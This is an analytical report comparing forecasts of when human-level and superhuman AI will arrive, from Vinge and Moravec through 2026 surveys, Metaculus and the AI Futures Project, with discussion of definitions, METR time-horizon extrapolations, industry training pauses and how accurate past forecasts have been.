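|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | By 2000 | Hardware and software | Wrong |
| Vinge, 1993 | By 2023, or 2030 at the latest | Mainly hardware | First date missed, limit still open |
| Moravec, 1988 | 2010 on supercomputers | Hardware | Wrong |
| Moravec, 1999 | 2040 | Hardware | Open |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2029 | Mainly hardware | Open |
| Legg, 2001 | 50% by 2028 | Mainly hardware | Open |

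The AI Futures Project thinks this method has a surprisingly good record compared with what most people would have predicted at the time. That seems fair for Kurzweil and Legg, whose dates no longer look eccentric. But Moravec's first date was wrong, and people tend to remember the old forecasts that proved accurate.

### Doubts in 1998

Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated Vinge's ideas on an email list, and Robin Hanson published a selection of the posts. Hanson took Vinge to be claiming that progress speeds up when the processors behind it run faster. He objected that progress accelerated greatly over most of the past hundred thousand years although human brains ran no faster, and that computers became vastly faster in the twentieth century without much effect on the rate of progress.

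Hal Finney replied that computers might make little difference until they passed some threshold. He expected them to account for most of the world's combined human and computer brainpower within a few decades. Hanson answered that even this might only make the economy double every two years, and he doubted that was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. He also complained that Vinge would not defend his opinions about timing.

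Hanson mostly objected to claims about how quickly the world would change once superhuman intelligence existed. But he was right to doubt that anyone could predict its arrival from processor speed alone. Computers reached Carlsmith's estimate for the brain years ago, and superhuman intelligence has not yet arrived.

### How the definition moves the date

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It collected answers for its fourth round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at leading AI venues. About 10% replied, and the analysis included 1,580 answers.

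Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead when machines could take over every occupation, the date was 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation, and the second date should be no later than the first. It is 56 years later, and AI Impacts is not sure why.

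The answers are also old. The best model had a time horizon of about 40 minutes when the researchers answered, and at least 16 hours in May 2026.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. The survey defines AGI as a commercially available AI system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date is 2047.

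The 2050 date assumes that it happens this century, which leaves out the 20% chance that it does not. For an overall chance of 50%, the conditional chance has to reach 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. That is halfway between 50% and 75%, so the overall even-odds date is about 2057, halfway between the dates for those two chances. This is approximate because medians from different questions do not combine exactly.

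Metaculus gives much earlier dates for easier goals. On 26 July 2026, its list of AGI questions showed August 2028 for "weakly general AI", which has to pass a fixed set of tests, and October 2032 for a general system that also has to do a robotics task.

| Who answered, and when | What has to happen | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes a fixed set of tests | 2028 |
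| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes harder tests, including robotics | 2032 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | AI outperforms strong professionals in all non-physical work | 2050 if before 2100, about 2057 overall |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines can take over every occupation | 2098 |

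Some researchers think AI already meets a loose definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). In October 2026, Cybernews asked 103 researchers about systems that match a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22% thought such a system already existed and another 44% expected one within five years. Yet 52% thought AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, so some of them evidently expect that breakthrough soon. The sample is small, but differing definitions explain much of the disagreement about dates.

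### The AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project has some of the earliest dates. One of its milestones is the automated coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for this from late 2029 to mid-2028, mostly because time horizons had grown faster than expected. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave these dates:

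| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Their simplest method extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that programmers already worked twice as fast with AI, that the gain (the speedup minus 1) doubled every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a 20-fold speedup. Growing the gain from 1 to 19 takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder in May 2028. But METR measured speedups of only 1.04 to 1.2 in a study, though it thought these figures were too low. Starting from 1.2, the same calculation gives May 2029. Starting from 2 but with the gain doubling every ten months, it gives early 2030.

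In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved their forecast dates much earlier. They forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. By this they mean AI that a company would rather use without human researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

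Their main reason was METR's investigation inside Anthropic, from which they calculated that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

The public evidence for such a large change is thin. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), but outsiders cannot check most of what they found. Lifland and colleagues used several methods, which gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Most of these methods depend on METR's report or on Anthropic's own figures, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Zvi put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but barring a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close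 to one existed by the end of 2028.

### From human-level to superhuman

Most of these dates are for human-level AI or for AI that excels at research. Forecasters disagree widely about how long superintelligence would take after that. Vinge thought that once a machine equalled a human, people could build more intelligent ones "shortly thereafter". Moravec forecast in 1999 that machines would far surpass humans by 2050, ten years after reaching human level. Kurzweil put 16 years between human-level AI and his Singularity, which is not quite the same thing as the first superintelligence.

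Müller and Bostrom (2025), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, report a survey from 2012 and 2013 that asked experts how soon superintelligence would follow human-level AI. The experts gave a 50% chance that AI could do most human professions as well as a typical person by 2040 to 2050. They gave a 10% chance of superintelligence within two years of AI reaching that level and a 75% chance within thirty years.

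In December 2025, Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow the automated coder within one year, and 60% within three. His interval starts at a less advanced stage of AI than the others, since an automated coder can still be worse than people at choosing what to research, so he expected progress in the last part of the interval to be even faster. He expected this speed because of recursive self-improvement, which forecasters in 2012 could not yet see in any company's records.

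| Forecast | Starting point | Time to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | Human-equivalent machine | Short, no figure |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | AI that can do most professions | 10% within 2 years, 75% within 30 |
| Moravec, 1999 | Human-level AI in 2040 | About 10 years |
| Kurzweil | Human-level AI in 2029 | 16 years, to the Singularity |
| Lifland, 2025 | Automated coder | 30% within 1 year, 60% within 3 |

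Researchers closer to the work agree no more than others do. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), all but two participants were willing to discuss an intelligence explosion as if it followed naturally from automating AI research, but they differed greatly on when it would start and how fast it would go. In the Cybernews survey, 22% thought AGI already existed and 6% thought superintelligence did, so at least some respondents believe that AGI has arrived but superintelligence has not.

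Genewein and colleagues give no numerical forecast. They think effective compute could grow another thousandfold by the end of the decade, but also that current methods might reach their limits by then. They warn that when growth is exponential or faster, small uncertainties expand so quickly that a median date may be of little use.

Nobody in the table used a standard as high as DeepMind's. Lifland requires a superintelligence to exceed the best humans by twice as much as those humans exceed the median professional, which is still a comparison with individuals. A system could meet that standard and still perform worse than tens of thousands of experts working together for ten years.

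### Forecasts about networks

Respondents to the survey questions described here were not asked for separate dates for a network and a single machine. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about a "commercially available AI system", and AI Impacts asked about machines in general. Either description could fit one model or thousands of agents sold as one product.

Metaculus comes closest to distinguishing single machines from networks. Its rules require a single unified system and exclude one cobbled together from specialised parts, which would rule out some forms of patchwork AGI. But it has no matching question about patchwork AGI, so the two dates cannot be compared. The AI Futures Project's milestones depend on what all of a company's AI workers can do together. This report counts such a workforce as a network, but the forecasts do not separate the benefit of more agents from the benefit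 of a better model.

Someone who expects a network to come first and someone who expects a single machine to come first can give the same year. The survey answers therefore don't show which route most experts favour, how far apart they would date the two, or whether the people who give early dates are the ones who count networks.

Vinge ranked the possibilities in 1998, though he called it foolish to bet. He thought the most likely outcome was a very sudden takeoff from "fine-grained" distributed systems, meaning computing spread over a great many small devices. He ranked no Singularity at all second, because people would never learn to manage complex software. Amplified human intelligence tied for third with "Metaman", the idea of human society and its technology as one superorganism. A single AI was not among the top four. The ranking is one person's guess, but it shows that Vinge, who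 made the 2005–2030 forecast, leaned towards networks.

### Twenty-four doublings

METR's time horizons allow a crude estimate of how far current AI is from DeepMind's bar. Ten thousand experts who each work 2,000 hours a year for ten years put in 200 million hours. That is 12.5 million times the 16-hour horizon of May 2026, or about 24 doublings. A single expert's share is 20,000 hours, about 10 doublings away.

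| Time per doubling | Whole project (24 doublings) | One expert's ten years (10 doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days (METR's trend since 2024) | 6 years | 2½ years |
| 4 months (Kokotajlo's estimate in April 2026) | 8 years | 3½ years |
| 7 months (average since 2019) | 14 years | 6 years |

The right-hand column seems to favour a network, because ten thousand agents with a ten-year horizon could in principle do what one agent could do only after 24 doublings. But this assumes that the agents can divide the problem and combine their results as well as human experts do, and no experiment has shown that for a project of this size.

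Neither column is a forecast. A time horizon describes one coherent task that one person could do, whereas a project for ten thousand people also involves dividing the work, settling disagreements and abandoning ideas that fail. The 16-hour figure is also for a 50% success rate on software tasks, while DeepMind's definition requires reliable success in virtually every field and in a tenth of the time.

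The calculation also extends the trend far beyond its data. Going from GPT-4's four minutes to 16 hours took about 8 doublings, and the calculation needs another three times as many. The AI Futures Project's rule of thumb is that a trend will probably last about as long as it has lasted so far. By that rule, the fast trend since 2024 would support a forecast of two or three years, not six.

The length of the tasks AI can do may grow more slowly if companies run short of chips, money or electricity. It may grow faster if AI accelerates research, or because steady doubling would never produce an AI that can do tasks of any length. In December 2025, when Kokotajlo replaced an accelerating curve with a steady one and kept everything else the same, his forecast date for an automated coder moved five years later, to 2034.

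### Deliberate delay

Vinge did not expect anyone to stop the technology. He argued that every advance in automation gives such an advantage that a ban would only ensure someone else developed it first. But companies began to hold back in 2026.

In August, Axios reported that after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had put a two-week pause on some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, and Anthropic said it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Insider.gr's Greek account of a September Bloomberg article quotes an analyst who saw safety becoming a more direct limit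 on the development of leading models.

These pauses are short compared with the uncertainty in any forecast. If capability doubles every four months, a two-week pause sets progress back by little more than a tenth of a doubling. Rivals may keep working during a pause, and the company can keep installing chips and use them afterwards to catch up. Shelving a release delays the technology even less, because the model already exists. It could still delay the Forecasting Research Institute's date, which requires a commercial product.

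A long pause across the whole industry could matter much more, and the earliest forecasts leave it out. In August, Lifland and colleagues made their dates conditional on development going as fast as technically feasible, and in November on "no substantial deliberate slowdown", though they were also calling for one. AI Impacts' 2023 survey likewise assumed that science would continue undisrupted. The Forecasting Research Institute and Metaculus ask what will happen, so their respondents should allow for pauses, regulation and war. These different assumptions explain some of the gap between 2027 and 2050, but probably not most of it, because the definitions and forecasters also differ.

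### The forecasters' record

Forecasters do fairly well over short periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for benchmarks related to AI research was mostly accurate a year ahead. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected the best 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes before the survey had closed.

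The same experts gave even odds of reaching 8 hours by 2030. Getting there from 3.1 hours would take about 1.4 doublings, or ten months at METR's slower rate of one doubling every seven months. The experts may expect a sharp slowdown, or their answers may be inconsistent, as people's answers to separate questions often are.

Longer-range forecasts have changed a great deal. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), also by the AI Futures Project, lists the past medians of two of the project's members. Kokotajlo's median for AGI fell from about 2070 in 2018 to 2027 in late 2022, then rose to the end of 2030 by January 2026. Lifland's fell from 2060 to 2031, then rose to 2035. Some changes had causes other than new evidence. In 2025 the group's date for automated coding moved three to five years later, mainly because its members had improved their model,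 partly by correcting mistakes in it.

Surveys of researchers have shifted too. Over AI Impacts' four rounds, the forecast date for machines that outperform people at every task went from 2061 to 2059, 2047 and then 2042. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a tendency to place AGI 15 to 25 years away regardless of when the forecast is made, though the evidence comes from a limited dataset. AI Impacts' results only partly fit that pattern, since the date was 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away in 2024. But the last two rounds fall within the range, as does the Forecasting Research Institute's 2050, so the tendency may still affect current forecasts.

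Forecasts also depend on who answers. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The staff know more about the newest models, but people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to join such a company. The AI Impacts survey probably has the opposite problem, because it samples published authors and leading companies publish less than they used to.

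Question wording matters even within one panel. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) criticised a question that made respondents choose among three prepared scenarios for 2030.

Surveys are therefore good evidence that informed people now expect advanced AI much sooner than they did ten years ago and still disagree by decades, but poor evidence for any particular year. People who accurately forecast next year's benchmark results have not shown that they can predict when superhuman intelligence will arrive, because nobody has yet predicted that correctly. Several forecasts can be checked within a few years: the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, Legg gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028, Kurzweil's date is 2029, and Vinge's range ends in 2030.
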